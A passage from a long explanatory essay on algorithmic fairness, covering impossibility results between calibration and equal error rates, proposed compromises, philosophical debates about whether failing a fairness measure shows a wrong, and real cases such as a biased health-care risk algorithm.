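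Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method does better, provided nobody can improve the original predictions. They also prove that a calibrated score can't equalize two kinds of error between groups unless it is perfect. They call their method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it randomly selects the people who lose out.

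The researchers tested the method on three datasets. When they equalized underestimates of income for women and men, the gap in overestimates grew. When they predicted heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, the method did little harm because the two groups already had nearly the same weighted total of errors. The method failed on COMPAS because, even if every white defendant had received the average risk for white defendants, those who did not reoffend would still have had lower scores than Black defendants who did not reoffend.

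### Calibrated scores, equal-error decisions

A rejected applicant may care more about the decision than about her exact score. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) therefore require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates across groups only for the decisions, which are made by applying the same threshold to everyone's score.

Suppose a default cost the lender only three times what a repaid loan earns, so that its threshold was 0.75. It could then replace its scores with these:

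| Group | New score | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 494 | 445 | 49 | approve |
| A | 0.54 | 506 | 275 | 231 | reject |
| B | 0.76 | 388 | 296 | 92 | approve |
| B | 0.30 | 612 | 184 | 428 | reject |

To get these numbers, the lender randomly picks 206 of the 700 high scorers in A and moves them into the lower band. In B, it randomly picks 88 low scorers and moves them into the upper band. Each new score matches the share of people with that score who repay, so the scores are calibrated. The decisions also have equal error rates, since the lender approves about 62% of creditworthy people and 18% of would-be defaulters in each group.

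The lender's profit would fall from 600 units to 318. Among approved borrowers, 76% in B would repay, compared with 90% in A. Of the 88 people in B who gain a loan, 62 would default. The lender also has to know each applicant's group, and the scheme works only if whoever makes the decisions can't see the original scores. A loan officer who could see them would have no commercial reason to approve someone with a 30% chance of repaying.

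Reich and Vijaykumar prove exactly when this is possible. In each group, the share of approved people who repay must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of rejected people who would have repaid must be below it. With its usual threshold of 6/7, the lender could meet these conditions and keep error rates equal only by refusing everyone. With equal error rates, for 6/7 of B's approved borrowers to repay, about 94% of A's approved borrowers would have to repay, but even among the people in A whom the lender can identify as most likely to repay, only 90% do.

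The method worked on COMPAS. Reich and Vijaykumar converted the scores into probabilities and set the threshold at 0.54, which matched the lowest score that ProPublica had treated as high risk. The new scores were calibrated for Black and white defendants, and the decisions had equal error rates for the two groups. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution because they required defendants who did not reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar required only that the same share of those defendants score above the threshold.

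They also simulated a lender that used answers from a large US household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. This time they equalized only the approval rates of creditworthy people with more and less education.

| Method | Creditworthy people approved (more education, less education) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score from all the data | 79.5%, 66.1% | 0.517 |
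| Calibrated score with equal approval of creditworthy people | 72.7%, 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate score without sensitive features | 60.3%, 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equalizing the rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving out sensitive features, which many people would consider fairer, raised it by 14% and made creditworthy people in both groups less likely to get a loan. But creditworthy people with more education did best under the most accurate score, so equalizing the rates left them worse off.

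### Asking for less than calibration

Another approach keeps equal error rates and relaxes calibration. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking*, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. Suppose two-thirds of one group have the outcome and everyone in that group scores 5/6, while one-third of another group have it and everyone there scores 1/2. The scores are too high by 1/6 in both groups, so they satisfy base rate tracking but not calibration.

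Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this weaker condition conflicts with equal error rates, again measured by average scores. Suppose creditworthy people average 0.8 and would-be defaulters 0.4 in both A and B. The overall averages are then

0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.688 in A, and

0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52 × 0.4 = 0.592 in B.

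The groups' average scores differ by 9.6 points, but base rate tracking requires them to differ by 24 points, the same as the base rates. In general, the difference between the groups' average scores is the difference in base rates multiplied by the gap between the two classes' average scores, here 0.8 − 0.4. The difference in average scores can match the difference in base rates only if that gap is 1, which means perfect prediction.

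Stewart and colleagues report the same conflict when base rate tracking compares ratios instead of differences. An exception would be a lender that approved no defaulters and exactly half of the creditworthy people in each group. Its error rates would be equal across groups, and the ratio of its approval rate to the base rate would be 1/2 in both.

A much weaker condition, *Spanning*, does hold together with equal error rates. It requires each group's base rate to lie somewhere between the lowest and highest scores in that group. Six people are enough to show that both conditions can hold when base rates differ:

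| | Scores of people who have the outcome | Scores of people who don't | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 2 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In both groups, the average score is 2/3 for people who have the outcome and 1/3 for people who don't, so the error rates are equal. Each base rate is also within the range of its group's scores. The scores aren't calibrated, because everyone who scores 2/3 has the outcome, rather than two thirds of them. They also fail base rate tracking, because the average score is 1/9 above the base rate in Group 1 and 1/9 below it in Group 2.

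Spanning avoids the conflict because it restricts only the range of the scores, not their average. It still rules out some bad scores, such as a risk score that puts every member of a group above the group's true rate. But it is very easy to satisfy. If approval counts as a score of 1 and refusal as 0, any lender that approves at least one person and refuses at least one in each group will pass. Defenders of spanning accept this and present it only as a minimum, to be combined with other conditions.

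### Allowing small gaps

Few people would object if a lender refused 12% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 13% in another. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked which fairness measures can be satisfied together if they need only be nearly equal across groups.

They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly. Suppose each may differ by up to γ between two groups whose base rates differ by g. Of all conceivable pairs of error rates for one group, the share that can meet this standard is

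4γ/g − 4γ²/g²,

as long as γ is no more than half of g. For the lender's base rates and a tolerance of 5 points, γ = 0.05 and g = 0.24, which gives about 66%. The share is large because base rates affect accuracy only when a model makes one kind of error more often than the other. If it misclassifies 20% of creditworthy people and 20% of defaulters, its accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate.

Accuracy is less useful to an institution that can select only a few people, so Bell and colleagues also studied PPV, the share of selected people who have the outcome. They found no simple formula, so they rounded every rate to a whole percentage and counted the possible combinations by computer. The total across all base rates rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by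 less than 20 points, especially when both rates were close to 50%.

They then used five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and Bangladeshi diabetes patients. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a trait such as sex or race, they looked for a set of people whose selection would nearly equalize all three measures. They found one in 29 cases. One of the failures was a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The base rates differed more, by 21 points, for travel time and race in American census data, but they still found a set there because those rates were closer to 50%.

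The search used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows only that a suitable selection exists. Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find such a selection from the facts available beforehand.

They also found that selecting fewer people can make the measures easier to reconcile, partly because predictions are safest for the people at the top of a list. But the lender can also stay within a tolerance by refusing people it would have approved, without giving anyone else a loan. Suppose it draws lots among its high scorers and makes 360 loans instead of 1,000, with 210 going to A and 150 to B. In both groups, 90% of the borrowers repay. The lender approves 26% of A's creditworthy people and 28% of B's, along with 7.5% of A's defaulters and 2.9% of B's. Every gap is under 5 points, mainly because the lender approves so few people that all the error-related rates are low.

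Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that some disparities would remain even if fairness measures never conflicted. If the best possible rule misclassifies 20% of one group, any rule with the same error rate for every group must misclassify at least 20% of the whole population. A model may also be too simple to capture the patterns in one group, however much data it has. Both points are persuasive. Than also claims that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfect rule exists, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It shows that for any learning method, there are cases where the ratio between two groups' error rates is at least about 1/4 on average. This doesn't rule out a ratio of 1, which would mean equal error rates.

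### How accuracy limits the total

The compromises so far trade one gap for another, and there is an equation for how much there is to trade. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume that a score is *globally calibrated*, meaning that a share p of all the people with score p have the outcome when we don't separate the groups. They prove that

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × [P(G = B | Y = 1) − P(G = B | Y = 0)].

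Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates at the same score, and imbalance is the difference between their average scores among people with the same outcome. Both are B's figure minus A's. A weight is larger when it covers more people and when both groups are well represented among them. The weight for creditworthy people, for example, is their share of all applicants multiplied by the shares of A and B among them, or 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144.

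The mean squared error on the right side is the average squared difference between people's scores and their outcomes, which are 1 or 0. For the lender, it is 0.09 among people who score 0.9 and 0.21 among people who score 0.3. Half of the applicants have each score, so the average is 0.15. People in B make up 40% of those who would repay (480 of 1,200) and 65% of those who would default (520 of 800). The right side is therefore 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.65) = −0.0375.

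The table checks this against the left side, then repeats the calculation with the rent records for B.

| B's figure minus A's | Weight | Gap now | Contribution now | Gap with rent records | Contribution with rent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate at the same score | varies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score of people who would repay | 0.144 | −0.1875 | −0.0270 | +0.0225 | +0.0032 |
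| Average score of people who would default | 0.091 | −0.1154 | −0.0105 | −0.3092 | −0.0281 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.0375** | | **−0.0249** |

The impossibility theorem for calibration and equal average scores follows from the identity. If every gap on the left is zero, the right side must be zero too, so either the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. By the same identity, if the lender equalized average scores without changing its accuracy, the whole −0.0375 would come from miscalibration, and on balance people in B would repay less often than people in A with the same scores.

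The lender can't change the groups' shares on the right, but better predictions reduce the mean squared error. Using the rent records lowers it from 0.15 to just under 0.10, so the total shrinks by a third. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when the outcome is yes or no.

That is true of the total, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total. With the rent records, the gap between creditworthy people almost disappears and slightly favors B, while the gap between defaulters nearly triples. Someone who thinks the gap between defaulters matters most could say the lender had become less fair. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the identity is descriptive and doesn't establish which gaps are acceptable.

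They tested the formula on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, which cover income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model on progressively more features. Total unfairness stayed close to the formula's predictions and shrank as the models became more accurate. They then tried fairness methods from two popular software libraries. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and often raised the total by making predictions less accurate. On COMPAS, penalizing the gap between groups among people who reoffended reversed the gap among people who did not.

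The conflict can disappear if a model predicts an amount instead of a yes-or-no outcome. In an example adapted from their paper, borrowers repay anywhere from none to all of a loan, with every share equally likely. A model's only input is whether someone will repay more than half, and it predicts 75% if so and 25% if not. Group B makes up 90% of those who repay less than half and 10% of those who repay more. The predictions are right on average in each group, and two people who repay the same share always get the same prediction. Both hold even though people in B repay 30% on average and people in A repay 70%. The example assumes that, within each half, group membership is unrelated to how much someone repays, which would rarely be exactly true.

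### How much fairness a useful decision allows

The accounting identity covers only three kinds of gap. Even if a lender made all three small, some other test would still show a difference between the groups, because Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist is enough to certify a model as fair.

How much a checklist misses depends on the tests in it. Smola and Smola calculated which tests would leave the smallest difference undetected in the worst case. On COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two of these tests. But the tests are mathematical combinations of people's features with no obvious moral meaning, so a regulator couldn't simply replace equal error rates with them.

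Smola and Smola also derived a limit on approximate fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, it applies to the difference between the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), which measures how well the lender tells creditworthy people from defaulters. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

Reich and Vijaykumar's method produced decisions for the lender that are as close to fairness as this limit allows. They approve 62% of creditworthy people and 18% of defaulters, a difference of 44 points. With base rates 24 points apart, the gaps on the right must add up to at least 0.24 × 0.44, or about 10.6 points. The error rates are equal, and the approval rates, 49.4% and 38.8%, differ by that minimum. To bring the approval rates closer while keeping the error rates equal, the lender would have to become worse at telling good borrowers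 from bad ones.

In experiments on COMPAS and two income datasets, methods that try to remove information about group membership from people's features mostly fell well short of the limit. Smola and Smola reached it, up to a point, by choosing a separate and partly random threshold for each group. Title VII bans separate thresholds, so the best mathematical compromise may be illegal for an employer.

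### Which pairs hold together

The table assumes that base rates differ. If they were equal, all of these conditions could hold together.

| Conditions | When they hold together |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only if the decisions are no better than a lottery |
| Calibration and equal selection rates | Never if every possible threshold must select equal shares; possible for one set of decisions if the lender scores or selects the groups differently |
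| Calibration and equal average scores for people with the same outcome | Only with perfect prediction |
| Calibration and equal average scores for one outcome only | Sometimes, by making the scores less informative for one group |
| Calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates | If predictions are accurate enough for the threshold in both groups |
| Base rate tracking and equal average scores for people with the same outcome | Only with perfect prediction |
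| Spanning and equal error rates | Often, but Spanning requires very little |
| Equal PPVs and equal error rates, exactly | Only if the lender approves no defaulters or approves nobody who would repay |
| Equal PPVs and equal error rates, within a few points | Often possible in principle, especially if base rates are close or predictions are accurate |

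## Does failing a fairness measure show that someone was wronged?

The lender's scores are calibrated, but its decisions fail the tests of equal selection rates and equal error rates. Several philosophers think these failures don't prove that the lender wronged people in B, because a procedure that wrongs nobody can fail the same tests.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the argument using an example with coins. He examines eleven measures that researchers have proposed as conditions of fairness. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail one of them, he reasons, then fairness doesn't require passing it. He considers only unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to.

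In his example, everyone gets a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as the score, and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do better. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their labels.

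| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People with tails wrongly predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People with heads wrongly predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
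| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The scores are calibrated, but the predictor fails all ten of the other measures. The impossibility theorems can't explain this, because the base rates are equal. The predictor makes more mistakes in Room 2 because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes their flips harder to predict. Reading the labels doesn't seem to wrong anyone in that room.

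Hedden concludes that none of the eleven measures, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. He defends calibration by arguing that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to.

He doesn't think calibration is enough. If the lender ignored everything about people in B except their group, it would give each of them a score of 0.48. Those scores would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 1,000 people, including the 300 it now approves.

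### How people differ from coins

Hedden accepts that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, are bases of historical oppression and influence people's features. He replies that one counterexample refutes a claim about what fairness always requires. He is right, but a critic can make a narrower claim, that error rates must be equal when group membership has shaped people's features. His coin example doesn't refute this claim, because the rooms had no effect on anyone's coin. Hedden also considers a version in which people acquire their features through an unjust process, but he still assigns them to rooms at random afterwards.

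In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that she wrote with three colleagues. Their view is that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is where the score comes from. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a lender estimates an applicant's chance from how other people repaid. Another is that the lender could choose to improve its model by buying rent records, whereas nobody could improve on the coin predictor. A reliable applicant whom the lender refuses can therefore complain that a better estimate was available, but nobody in Room 2 can.

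### One threshold, different error rates

The coins are an extreme case of a problem statisticians call *infra-marginality*. Using the same risk threshold for two groups treats them alike at the margin, so the riskiest person a lender would approve in group A is as risky as the riskiest it would approve in group B. But each group's error rates also depend on people further from the threshold, and therefore on how risk is distributed within the group.

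*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) uses diabetes screening as one of its examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5%, and that each person's risk is either 1% or 3%. In one group of 1,000 people, 400 have the higher risk, and in another group of 1,000, 700 do. Among people without diabetes, the doctors then screen about 40% of the first group and 70% of the second.

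To equalize those rates, they could stop screening about 300 higher-risk people in the second group, which would leave about nine people with diabetes undiagnosed. Or they could screen about 300 people in the first group whose risk is 1%. That would find about three people with diabetes, but at that risk the costs of screening outweigh its expected benefit.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that enforcing formal fairness measures can hurt the groups they are supposed to protect. They also consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, and prove that, for a broad range of such goals, common fairness rules almost always produce a less prepared and less diverse class than the college could have admitted by pursuing its goals directly. A 2019 bill in Idaho would have written one such measure into law by requiring pretrial risk assessments to have equal error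 rates across groups, but it never passed.

This defense of a common threshold depends on the risk estimates being accurate. When uneven policing inflates one group's scores, judges who apply the same threshold to everyone unknowingly hold that group to a stricter standard.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends the use of error rates to assess fairness by separating belief from action. Calibration and equal PPVs bear on how much a decision-maker should trust a score, but fairness usually concerns how people are treated. Her example is a doctor who recommends rabies shots for a baby after the family found a bat in the house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies is fatal. What the doctor should do depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on what is probably true.

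Courts also weigh one kind of mistake against another, as in the traditional maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If juries applied that standard to white defendants but convicted Black defendants who were merely more likely guilty than not, they would plainly be discriminating. Hellman therefore suggests comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). The software seems to give more weight to missing a dangerous person when that person is Black.

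Hellman warns that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but don't establish it. If police arrested 100 people at random, a fair court would free far more than ten for each person it convicted, because it would have no evidence against most of them. The lender counts a default as six times as costly as a repaid loan is profitable, whichever group the borrower is from, even though its ratios of 2 in A and 0.13 in B might suggest that it minds defaults much more in B.

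Hellman's separation of belief from action also has a limit. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. Judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant, as if the judges had deliberately set a lower threshold for Black defendants. What a score means therefore matters to fairness once someone acts on it. Hellman could agree, since she thinks a test that is less accurate for one group can be unfair, depending on whether its errors help or hurt that group.

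### Filbert's grade

Long denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading papers from two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in both sections one in five of those Bs should have been an A. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 wrongly get a B (10%), as do 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%).

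Filbert, one of those four, complains that students in his section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same B in either section, so he has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. Long argues that nobody can complain that a difference between groups is unfair unless it gives someone a reason to prefer being in the other group. Filbert can still complain that his own grade is wrong.

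Long thinks equal error rates are appealing partly because of cases where the truth is known. If the lender knew which 1,200 applicants would repay but had money for only 900 loans, it should give each of them the same 75% chance. But it doesn't know who they are, so it can equalize their chances only by approving or refusing people with the same score at different rates in A and B. Long adds that equalizing error rates can hurt the people it seems to help. Suppose a city gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

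Whether Filbert's case shows much about the lender depends on what we hold fixed. An applicant in B with a score of 0.3 would have the same score in A if her file were the same. But if growing up in A would have given her a better school and a steadier job, she probably has a reason to wish she had been in A. Long could answer that her complaint is then against schools and employers, not the lender. That answer is fair unless the lender also has a duty not to add to the disadvantage they caused.

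### Nobody demands calibration in ordinary hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen's chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* challenges the remaining measure, calibration. He imagines a hiring committee in a field where past sexism kept most women from getting the experience they need. The committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
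|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who really are | 84% | 27% |

Researchers usually test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under men's and women's names. This committee would pass, because it treats identical applications identically. Yet when it judges someone qualified, it is right much more often about men than about women. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfair bias here, and he finds no good reason to judge software differently from a committee. He concludes that a lack of calibration isn't unfair when it merely reflects different base rates.

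He also uses Long's argument to criticize calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected might complain that most of the women it approved were unqualified too. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of approval would still have been 10%, so he has no reason to wish he had been one.

This comparison holds a person's true qualifications fixed, whereas Long holds the evidence about the person fixed. In the lender example, people who would repay have a 43.75% risk of refusal in B and a 12.5% risk in A. If we compare people with the same true outcome, someone in B who would repay has a reason to prefer being in A after all, and the complaint about error rates applies again.

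Hedden could agree that the committee is fair. Its yes-or-no judgments fail the test of equal PPVs, but so do his coin predictor's. But an employer that wants calibrated scores and knows only each applicant's sex and the committee's judgment would have to score approved men at 0.84 and approved women at 0.27. Hedden discusses a similar case, in which the coins have no labels but everyone in one room has a 0.1 coin and everyone in the other has a 0.3 coin. Calibrated scores must depend on the room. If he had to choose, he would keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership.

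The employer would then be marking a woman down because other women had been denied experience. Many people would call this discrimination, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Manhart* supports that view. Better evidence about each applicant could remove the conflict, but without it, calibration is hard to defend as a requirement of fairness. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, a later version of the argument, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness.

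### A fair prediction and a fair allocation

The measures may seem to conflict because people use one standard to judge both predictions and decisions. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, divides an automated decision into two stages. In lending, a model first uses data such as an applicant's income and payment history to estimate how likely she is to default. A separate rule then uses that estimate, and the value of each possible result, to decide whether she gets a loan. The prediction should be free of systematic errors about any group, and the decision should distribute loans according to principles of justice.

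On this view, the lender's predictions could be fair even if its distribution of loans was unjust, just as a map of poverty can be accurate even if the poverty is unjust. The two problems would also have different remedies. Correcting defaults recorded by mistake would improve the predictions, while a public guarantee for loans to low scorers in B would change who gets credit without changing anyone's score.

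The mathematical conflict remains even with this distinction. If justice required equal approval rates, the lender would still have to either set different thresholds for A and B or accept a large loss. But the conflict would be between accurate prediction and a just distribution, so it would no longer be a reason to think that fairness contradicts itself.

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, goes further, arguing that matching, which means comparing only people who are alike in chosen respects, can resolve the conflict between equal error rates and equal PPVs. As a simple illustration, suppose we match the lender's applicants by score, taking 300 high scorers and 300 low scorers from each group. In each matched group, 360 people would repay, the lender refuses 25% of them, and 90% of the people it approves repay. Error rates and PPVs are both equal across the groups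 because matching has made the base rates equal.

But any rule that depends only on the score would pass this test, even if the score was unjust. Matching people by income or work history would make the test stricter, but someone would then have to decide which of those differences are legitimate. People must make the same decision when they divide a gap into explainable and bad discrimination.

Some scholars doubt that a prediction can be unfair. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that fairness concerns what decisions do to people's lives. Hedden is less sure, because a belief can seem objectionable in itself. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Her assumption that he was staff seems objectionable even apart from her request.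 It is harder to say whether a score that nobody sees or uses can be unfair.

### What a test of one decision leaves out

Other critics, including Ben Green and Anna Lauren Hoffmann, object to testing decisions one at a time because measuring one decision leaves the hierarchy behind it untouched. A model can pass a formal test and still help to keep one group below another. For example, if the lender's refusals keep lowering B's base rate, an auditor could find each year's new model perfectly calibrated while B falls further behind.

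Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, add that leading definitions of fairness legitimize inequality that people attribute to merit, and leave out inequality within groups. If the lender used rent records, for example, it would approve 200 more people in B, but the scores of the other 500 would fall from 0.3 to 0.06. The gap between A and B would shrink, but the worst-off people in B might find it even harder to borrow anywhere. Abebe and Kasy would instead ask how introducing an algorithm changes inequality and who has the power to choose its goal. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximizing profit, and so reflect the interests of decision-makers.

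These critics are right that a profitable, well-calibrated lender can make an unjust society worse, but that doesn't mean the lender should fix the problem by changing its model. Hedden compares the choice to a charge for driving in a crowded city, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to charge everyone and cut poor people's taxes. He accepts that such a remedy may be politically impossible, and that if so, there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. He and the structural critics could therefore recommend the same action, even if they disagreed about whether to call the algorithm unfair.

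The legal scholar Aziz Huq suggests a wider comparison, which judges a criminal justice tool by its effects on a minority as a whole, including people it protects from crime. Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group can't cancel unfairness to others. Suppose an exam wrongly fails many well-prepared men, and this helps unprepared men who never took it get jobs. The men who failed would hardly accept that the exam had treated men fairly.

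### A failed test as evidence

Failing a fairness measure can be evidence of a wrong even if the measure doesn't define the wrong, as a fever can be evidence of an infection. Hedden, Hellman, Long and Lippert-Rasmussen all accept some version of this, but they disagree about which measures fairness requires.

Failing a fairness measure is stronger evidence that someone was wronged if models rarely fail it when nobody was wronged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large gap in error rates appears in 90% of models whose use wrongs someone and 80% of other models. A person who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was wronged should raise that estimate to only 53% after seeing the gap. If the gap appeared in just 10% of the other models, the estimate should rise to 90%.

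When base rates differ, large gaps are common even in models that wrong no one, so the lender's gap is weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if A and B repaid at the same rate. The coin example shows that error rates can differ even when base rates are equal, but Hedden notes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, unlike his two rooms. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly thinks that if men and women were equally qualified on average, a lack of calibration might strongly suggest a biased committee.

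Hellman thinks unequal error ratios give people a reason to investigate, among other things, whether the records are accurate. A 1976 Supreme Court case concerned a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Justice Brennan doubted arrest figures that seemed to show young men drove drunk more often. He suggested that police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home.

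The other question is whether accurate records reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison for that reason may predict correctly, but it makes them suffer again because of what someone did to them.

An unequal error ratio can also affect how much an institution should spend on gathering more information. If rent records would cost the lender more than they would bring in, it has no financial reason to buy them. On Hellman's view, it still has a moral reason to consider buying them, because it refuses creditworthy people in B so much more often than those in A.

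## How close to fair do real systems come?

The lender could treat B better by paying for rent records. Whether a real institution has such a simple fix depends on what causes the unequal results and whether a fix that works on past records also works on new people.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use software to help choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

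The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a substitute for how sick the patient was. Sicker people usually cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two people have the same four chronic conditions. One lives near a clinic and has bills of $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has bills of $7,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second person as needing less help.

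Checking how well the model predicted its target, cost, would not have revealed this. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later paper on the same problem, the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. A score can therefore be calibrated for cost even when Black and white patients with the same score differ in health.

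Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

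The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. The manufacturer's check makes the finding more general, though it did not cover rival products. Changing what the algorithm predicts may also leave other problems in place. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to this case to examine the choice of risk factors. For instance, the number of times someone saw a doctor last year partly measures how easily that person can see one.

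Few people would object to this correction on principle, because the health systems wanted to help the sickest patients and the program was bad at finding them. The corrected program still differentiates between patients, but on a basis closer to the purpose of the extra care.

### Moving the cut-off

A model with a sensible target may still find people in need more easily in one group than in another. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests a correction for this disparity in four settings where an organization can't help everyone. Three of the settings came from projects with government agencies.

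| Program | What the model looks for | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people likely to go back to jail | White and non-white residents |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer neighborhoods |
| School support in El Salvador | 10,000 students likely to drop out | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
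| Crowdfunding for American classrooms | 1,000 projects likely to miss their funding goal | Richer and poorer schools |

Researchers compared true positive rates. Among people in Johnson County who will return to jail, this is the share that the outreach program reaches. Without a correction, the rate was about 50% higher for white residents, and the largest gap in El Salvador was 250%.

The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalize the true positive rates while keeping the total number of places the same. They set the cut-offs using records from one period and tested them on records from a later one. The gaps shrank substantially in all four settings, and the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome changed by less than one percentage point.

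Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the correction lost little accuracy because the lists were short. At the top of a ranking, the people just below the cut-off are almost as likely to need help as those just above it. If, to use invented numbers, the county gave 30 places to people with a 47% chance of returning to jail instead of people with a 50% chance, it could expect to reach about one fewer person who would have returned. The lender's scores drop from 0.9 to 0.3 with no borderline applicants in between, so every loan it moved from A to B would replace a likely repayment with a likely default.

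The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the correction equalizes only one error rate and lets the other measures differ. It adds to the feasibility study by Bell and colleagues, who used the true outcomes to search for nearly fair selections, because the models here had to choose people before anyone knew the outcomes.

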